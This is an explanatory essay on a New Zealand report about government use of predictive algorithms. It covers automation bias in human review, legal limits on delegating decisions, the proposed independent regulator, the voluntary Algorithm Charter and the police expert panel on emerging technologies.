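Training helps little because ignorance is not the main cause. Experts become complacent as readily as novices, and warning people about automation bias does not seem to reduce it. Adding a second checker can backfire, since people make less effort when they share a task. The four authors found two methods more promising. In one study, people who had to answer for their accuracy showed less bias. Employers can also plant errors to keep staff alert, although this works by making a reliable system seem less reliable. They thought both methods needed more research.

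A careless reviewer may do more than miss mistakes. Imagine a tool that makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, which corrects 100 decisions, but also wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the 9,500 good ones, which spoils 190. The agency now has 590 wrong decisions and a salary to pay. In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate, *d* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer spoils, review improves accuracy only when

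*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The better the tool, the harder this is to achieve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good decisions to spoil.

### "Better than human"

The four authors concluded that, with some exceptions, agencies should not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" at the task. Once a tool is that good, it hardly matters if people stop checking it, just as it hardly matters that few drivers supervise their automatic gearbox.

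It is hard to know when a tool has reached that level. One of their examples was software that correctly predicted 75 per cent of rulings by the United States Supreme Court, compared with 60 per cent for a group of 83 legal experts. Predicting rulings more accurately than the experts doesn't show that the software would be a better judge. Many government decisions raise the same problem, because there is no agreed right answer to score the person and the machine against.

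For tools that fall short, they recommended three strategies, which an agency can combine:

- Wait until the tool is nearly perfect.
- Divide the decision and automate only the parts that a machine can do reliably.
- Use a plainly imperfect tool as an aid, since staff who distrust it will keep thinking for themselves.

The last of these is their main exception to the rule, and they had reoffending scores in mind. A model can find patterns in thousands of records, more than any judge could read, and it doesn't get tired. But they urged great caution, because as a tool improves, people may slowly come to trust it more than they should.

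Their caution did not go far enough. How alert staff stay depends on how reliable they think a tool is, not on its actual reliability. The courts in Washington, D.C., trusted their youth risk assessment for years without good evidence, and staff using RoC*RoI had no obvious way to tell that it was overestimating some people's risk. An unreliable tool that is thought to be reliable may be the most dangerous kind, and the exception would allow its use. The strategy is safe only if someone independent measures the tool's errors and tells staff about them.

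### Dividing the work

The authors thought the most promising strategy was to divide the decision between the person and the machine. Suppose a decision has four parts, and a machine is clearly better than people at one of them. The machine should do that part alone, and a person should do the other three. The person does not supervise the machine, and in many cases should not even see its result. This gives the person real work to do, which is easier to concentrate on than watching a screen. Where the person and the machine are about equally good at a task, they can hand it back and forth, as a driver does with cruise control.

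Their example was ACC's claims system. Before it scores a claim, the software checks that the form is complete and looks for words that match a known type of accident. Staff take over when the software can't go further. The authors admired how this turned a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one, since the software can't refuse a claim on its own.

ACC is a good example of how to divide work safely between software and staff, but it is weak evidence that software can perform better than people. ACC accepts about 96 per cent of claims, so a program that approved everything would agree with staff about 96 per cent of the time. Staff review is also not fully separate from the software's decision, because an employee who receives a claim can infer that the software did not approve it and may read it more suspiciously. ACC could test for this by mixing in some claims that the software would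 have approved, without telling staff which ones.

### When human review is worth having

Gavaghan and colleagues did not want to remove people from every decision. A person can notice something that a model cannot take into account. In the 2007 case about keeping a man under supervision after prison, the Court of Appeal pointed out that if an accident left him tetraplegic, he would presumably no longer be at risk of reoffending, whatever his scores. But in another case that year, someone had miscalculated a score by hand, and the same court directed that judges should in future be given only electronically scored results of that test.

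The group suggested that officials reach their own view before looking at the algorithm's answer, and then use it to check their judgement. They also mentioned the written warnings that Wisconsin's judges must receive if they use COMPAS. They admitted that nobody yet knew whether either measure worked. Deciding first seems the better idea, because officials then have to think the case through themselves instead of just being told to be careful.

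European law has relied heavily on human involvement. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency might try to avoid this by having someone click "approve". Article 14 of the EU's later AI Act is more demanding. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed this rule until December 2027 at the earliest. The power to override is useful, but awareness of automation bias alone will change little if the research on training is right.

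### Fettering discretion and improper delegation

When New Zealand's parliament gives a minister or agency the power to decide something, that person or body must actually decide it. An official who mechanically follows a policy or a score is "fettering" their discretion, which is unlawful. It is also unlawful to delegate the decision to somebody else without parliament's permission, and Gavaghan and colleagues noted that rubber-stamping another's advice can count as doing so. According to the legal scholar Marion Oswald, whom they quoted, staff who rely unthinkingly on an agency's own algorithm may be fettering their discretion, and staff who do the same with an outside company's algorithm may be delegating the decision.

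The law still lets officials use a score as one piece of advice among others, but the control problem makes this hard to sustain. An agency might comply when it introduces a tool, then drift into illegality over the next two years as its staff learn that the tool is usually right. This could happen without anyone changing a rule or making a conscious decision.

One remedy is for parliament to explicitly permit the automation. The Courts Matters Bill, for example, provided for an automated system to set payment plans for fines, with a right to have a person review the result. Gavaghan and his colleagues thought agencies with a "better than human" tool could also rely on general delegation powers in existing laws, the oldest from 1988. That seems less secure, because a court might doubt that such powers cover delegation to a computer program. Gavaghan and his colleagues advised against seeking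 any such authority until a tool was good enough that complacency would do no harm.

Someone who wanted to challenge a decision on these grounds would struggle to prove what an official was thinking. Records of how often staff depart from a tool's recommendations would help. If an office had followed 10,000 recommendations in a row, a judge could reasonably question whether its staff were making the decisions themselves.

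## What regulator did the report propose, and what did New Zealand do instead?

Gavaghan and his colleagues proposed an independent regulator that could question an agency about a new predictive model, set conditions on its use and, in rare cases, forbid it. In 2020 New Zealand instead adopted a voluntary charter, which leaves agencies to judge their own algorithms. The police also set up a panel of outside experts, with Gavaghan as its first chair, but the panel can only give advice. At the end of 2025 the country still had no independent regulator for government algorithms.

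### Rights to reasons and information

New Zealanders already had some useful rights. Under section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982, someone affected by a government decision can ask for written reasons, including the agency's findings on the important facts. In *Re Vixen Digital* (2003), the High Court held that people with a stake in a decision, and any body with the power to review it, must be able to understand the reasons. An agency that gave only a model's score would probably fail that test. But Gavaghan pointed out in *Written evidence (NTL0047)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee in September 2021, that nobody had yet tested the right in a case about an algorithm.

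The Privacy Act lets people see the information an agency or company holds about them. In *Naidu v Australasian College of Surgeons* (2018), a doctor who had applied for specialist training asked for his file and received a sheet of coded scores summarising a referee's opinion of him. The sheet didn't show what the scores were out of or whether the college had weighted them. The tribunal ordered the college to supply "the key" to the codes. The case didn't involve an algorithm, but a risk score without a scale or an explanation is much the same kind of document.

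Gavaghan and colleagues wanted to strengthen these rights, but did not think that would be enough. They asked parliament to consider, for example, a right to "reasonable inferences", because it was unclear how far privacy law's protections covered a model's inferences about people, as opposed to the facts they supply.

One reason was that people can't complain about a tool they have never heard of. In 2020 a young person told a focus group run by the Digital Council, the advisory body Gavaghan had joined, "I wasn't aware at all of this kind of thing." People who do find out may lack the time, money or expertise to object, and they may also have to prove harm. In a 2010 case, the Privacy Commissioner found that a fully automated transfer of records from a debt collector to a credit reporter had breached the Privacy Act's accuracy rule, but the woman who complained could not show that the breach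 harmed her.

The other reason was that some harms can't be seen in any single case. A prisoner may discover that his own risk score is wrong without learning whether the tool makes the same mistake twice as often for Māori as for everyone else. Finding that out means comparing the scores and later records of thousands of people, which the agency has but the prisoner doesn't. This is the best argument in the report for a regulator, because improving individual rights wouldn't fix the problem.

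### The eight steps

The regulator was to work alongside the agencies' own checks. Gavaghan and colleagues admired one such check, the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework, a questionnaire that the Ministry of Social Development had developed with Tim Dare, an Auckland academic. The people building a tool answer questions about who might gain or suffer from it, whether they need the personal information and whether the tool could discriminate. This can catch problems while they are still easy to fix. But the public doesn't see the answers, and some harms appear only once a tool is in use.

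The report therefore outlined a process that begins with such a questionnaire and ends with a public report. For example, a housing agency might want to buy a model that predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent, so that staff can offer them help early.

| Step in the proposal | What might happen to the rent model |
|---|---|
| 1. The agency puts its plan through a self-assessment. | Staff record what data the model uses and whom it could harm. |
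| 2. The self-assessment produces a report on accuracy, privacy, human rights and transparency. | The report reveals that the supplier won't let outsiders inspect the model. |
| 3. If the agency's own reviewers are dissatisfied, it revises the plan. | The agency negotiates a contract that allows inspection. |
| 4. The agency sends a report to the regulator, with an accuracy rating. | It reports an AUC of 0.72. |
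| 5. The regulator clears the tool if it poses no new risks or the agency is managing them. | The regulator is not satisfied, because the agency hasn't compared errors across ethnic groups. |
| 6. The regulator can then demand information, set conditions or, rarely, refuse permission. | It gets the missing figures and allows the model, but only for offering help. |
| 7. The regulator registers the use, and the agency reports back every year or every three years. | A year later, the agency reports on how the model is working. |
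| 8. The regulator publishes an annual report on all registered tools, listing their inputs and outputs unless this would help people to game them. | Tenants can read that the model uses income and past arrears. |

If the agency later wanted to use the same scores to choose its tenants, it would have to go back to the first step even though the software hadn't changed, because families the model once helped could now lose the chance of a home.

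The report called independent and public oversight of accuracy "of central importance", yet the agency itself supplies the accuracy rating in step 4, and none of the eight steps explicitly requires the regulator to check or publish it. Elsewhere the authors suggested that the regulator's technical experts could validate a tool's accuracy before an agency used it. That validation should have been one of the steps. Without it, an agency like the Department of Corrections, whose RoC*RoI score overestimated some people's risk for years, could have sent the regulator a reassuring figure in good faith.

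### Medicines and hazardous substances

New Zealand already requires permission to sell some risky products. Under the Medicines Act 1981, a company must show that a new medicine is safe, effective and of good quality before the health minister consents to its sale. The company must then report any serious side effects, and the authorities can withdraw the medicine. The law on hazardous substances covers only those that are explosive, flammable or toxic enough to reach a minimum level, and its rules depend on how dangerous the substance is.

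Gavaghan and colleagues saw some merit in the second model, which would let the regulator ignore trivial tools and concentrate on dangerous ones. They also liked the American legal scholar Andrew Tutt's suggestion that a regulator should approve an algorithm for a particular use, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness. They accepted that some readers would find the comparison with drugs and poisons excessive, but replied that a bad algorithm can help keep someone in prison or take a child from its family.

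David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, thought they had not gone far enough. In the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of experts' reactions, he wrote that the report understated the risks. He wanted a regulator that, like a medicines agency, required independent studies to prove that an algorithm was effective. Inspecting a system and checking it against rules would not prove this.

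Parry was right to distinguish accuracy from effectiveness. The rent model might predict arrears very well and still do no good, perhaps because the advice staff give tenants is useless. The eight-step process might not reveal this, but a trial could, by offering help to only some of the tenants the model flags and comparing the two groups' arrears a year later. Trials take time, though, and would be harder to arrange for decisions such as parole, so it would be sensible to save them for tools that affect many people or could do serious harm.

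### Objections to a new regulator

Chris Reed, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that it was too early to create an AI regulator. He wrote that a regulator needs principles for reducing risk, and that nobody can devise these until the risks are at least partly known. Gavaghan and colleagues replied that this may be true of AI in general, but that the risks of predictive models in government are already fairly clear. They include inaccuracy, bias, secrecy and staff who stop thinking for themselves. The list may be incomplete, but a regulator can start work on the problems it knows about. Their reply is convincing, especially as some of the tools had been in use for almost twenty years.

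The House of Lords committee on AI, whose views on transparency the group had also criticised, preferred to leave regulation to the bodies that already oversee each sector. In New Zealand, these would have included the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. The objection was awkward for Gavaghan and colleagues because their own principles for good regulation included avoiding overlapping regimes. They gave three reasons for wanting a specialist body anyway:

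- **Diffuseness.** An agency with a new tool would have to deal with several regulators separately.
- **Capacity.** The extra work could overwhelm the existing regulators, as the Lords committee itself had recognised.
- **Expertise.** It was not clear that any of them knew how to test a model for accuracy or bias.

The second and third problems would go away if the government gave an existing regulator more money and some statisticians. Only the first is a reason to put a single body in charge, and that body need not be new. The report more or less conceded this when it pointed out that New Zealand had given the job of handling complaints about harmful online messages to Netsafe, an existing non-profit organisation.

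They preferred a "relatively 'hard-edged'" regulator that could demand answers and refuse permission, but offered "no detailed proposal" about its form. They also left open how it would force a department to obey, how it would decide which tools were risky enough to examine, and whether it should review tools already in use. They thought reviewing existing tools might not be much work, since the government's 2018 stocktake had found only 32 algorithms. They wanted the regulator to draw on expertise in computing, data analysis, law and ethics, and to include someone who could speak about Māori experience.

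The report proposed only that the government "consider" an independent watchdog, but Gavaghan and his co-author John Zerilli were less tentative in public. Articles listed by the New Zealand Law Foundation show them calling for one in late May and early June 2019 and warning that "we need to act now".

### The Algorithm Charter

In July 2020 the government launched the Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments that agencies can choose to sign. Signatories promise to manage bias, have their algorithms regularly peer-reviewed, explain how algorithms inform their decisions and give people a way to challenge those decisions. They also promise to consult those affected and to build a Māori perspective into how they develop and use algorithms.

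The Charter covers some things the proposed regulator might have missed. It has no technical definition of an algorithm because, according to data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, a very simple one can do as much harm as a very complex one. This broad scope fits the police's tick-box form for young offenders better than a rule about predictive models would. But data.govt.nz's *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* (2020) warned that some agencies had objected to an earlier draft because they considered a charter covering all algorithms unworkable, and that they would not sign one. Under the final version, each signatory should rate its algorithms by how likely they are to cause unintended harm and how serious the harm would be, then concentrate on those with the highest ratings.

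| | Proposed regulator | Algorithm Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Predictive models across government | Higher-risk algorithms of any kind, in agencies that sign |
| Who judges the risk | The agency, then the regulator | The agency |
| Enforcement | Conditions and, rarely, refusal | None |
| Outside scrutiny | The regulator examines new tools and new uses | Peer review, which the agency arranges |
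| Public record | A register and an annual report | Whatever each agency publishes |

The biggest weakness is that agencies assess their own risks. An agency that wrongly believes a tool is harmless may never apply the commitments to it, and outsiders may not notice. The Department of Corrections is a signatory, and its head of research thought RoC*RoI's errors were unlikely to have caused any injustice.

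In remarks to *The Guardian* quoted in Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches government algorithm standards* (2020), Gavaghan found "plenty to like" in the Charter and thought other governments could copy it. But he added that everything depended on how it was implemented, and that an oversight body covering the whole of government still seemed "a good idea".

Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing agencies and experts for data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). Almost everyone supported the Charter. Some signatories had set up ethics committees, listed their algorithms or begun asking suppliers harder questions, although the reviewers could not always tell whether the Charter was the reason. Many agencies were unsure which tools it covered, and some didn't know how to measure bias. Public reporting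 was "fragmented and incomplete". The reviewers' instructions excluded the Charter's voluntary nature from the review, but they still advised the government to create a register and consider an oversight body, two of the main things the Otago group had asked for.

### The police expert panel

The police did not sign the Charter at first. Earlier in 2020 they had tried Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that compares photographs with images gathered from the internet. The police then reviewed their trials of new technology and whether staff had told bodies such as the Privacy Commissioner about the risks (New Zealand Police, 2020). By September they had signed the Charter and, as Scoop reported, planned a panel of outside experts to review new tools.

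Gavaghan became chair of the police's expert panel on technology in March 2021, and its six members first met that April. According to New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on technology confirms terms of reference* (2021), the panel advises the Police Commissioner on the algorithms and trials that the police refer to it. It gives this advice in confidence, although the police have promised to publish it where they can. Unlike the proposed regulator, the panel cannot refuse permission.

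The panel still seems to have made a difference. One of the first tools it considered was an algorithm to help officers decide how to deal with a driver they had stopped. The panel warned against it. Gavaghan told RNZ (2021) that the members were "very concerned" because the algorithm could carry historic biases into future police decisions. He had made the general point to the news site Stuff in August 2019, saying that a computer is "only as good as the information that's fed into it". In July 2021 the police told the panel that they had dropped the algorithm.

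In *EPET 21.2 New Technology Framework and Updated Policy*, the Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies also commented on the police's draft rules for trying out new technology. The panel praised the rules' detail but objected that they seemed to cover how to use a tool rather than whether to use it at all. It proposed an "early exit point" for tools that the police did not need. It also objected that the draft treated thinking about Māori perspectives as the same thing as partnership with Māori. New Zealand Police reported in a written response, *Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies*, that they had clarified which technologies the rules covered and reworded several of the principles.

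Consultants who reviewed the panel in May 2023 found that its advice had been useful and had led the police to abandon some projects. They also found that few of the tools had yet gone from proposal to everyday use, so it was too early to judge the panel fully. New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies* names Michael Macaulay, a professor of public administration, as the new chair and still lists Gavaghan as a member.

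By September 2021 Gavaghan's emphasis had shifted a little. In his evidence to the British committee, he described in-house assessment followed by referral to an independent expert body as a "promising approach", and gave the police panel he then chaired as one example. He also asked for an up-to-date public register of government algorithms, since one-off stocktakes quickly become obsolete. A panel and a register would be useful, but they would still fall short of the regulator he had proposed two years earlier, because a department could ignore the panel's advice and risk only embarrassment.

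### The rules since then

The Charter is still in place. Its signatories have grown from 21 to 29 and include the police, but not the intelligence agencies. In December 2023 the government added a toolkit to help agencies carry out the Charter. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Impact Assessment user guide* takes staff through a questionnaire on a project's purpose, risks and governance. The questionnaire resembles the first two of the Otago group's eight steps.

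The later steps are mostly missing. According to johnielb's *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, part of a white paper self-published around the end of 2025, no agency had published a completed assessment in the toolkit's first two years. The government had dissolved the Digital Council, appointed an expert panel on AI without oversight powers, and promised a central register of AI by 2027. Separate guidance for generative AI had appeared alongside the Charter. In *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, johnielb complained that the two overlapped and that agencies had to work out how they fitted together.

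Canada shows that a government can require more without creating a new regulator. Its federal directive on automated decisions, which was still new when the 2019 report described it, requires departments to publish an impact assessment for each system. The requirements for review and human involvement get stricter as the possible harm increases. New Zealand could do the same with its existing toolkit by making publication compulsory.

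Privacy law has changed less than the Otago group hoped. In 2019 the Ministry of Justice considered calls for European-style rights over automated decisions and recommended leaving them out of the privacy bill then before parliament. It noted doubts, which the Otago group shared, about whether human review works and whether it is realistic to rely on individuals to complain. The bill became the Privacy Act 2020 without a general right to have a person review an automated decision. An amendment passed in 2025 requires agencies, with some exceptions, to tell people when they obtain their personal information from someone else, starting in May 2026. A tenant might learn that the housing agency had obtained her income from the tax department, but the amendment does not require the agency to tell her that it had used the figure to predict whether she would pay her rent.
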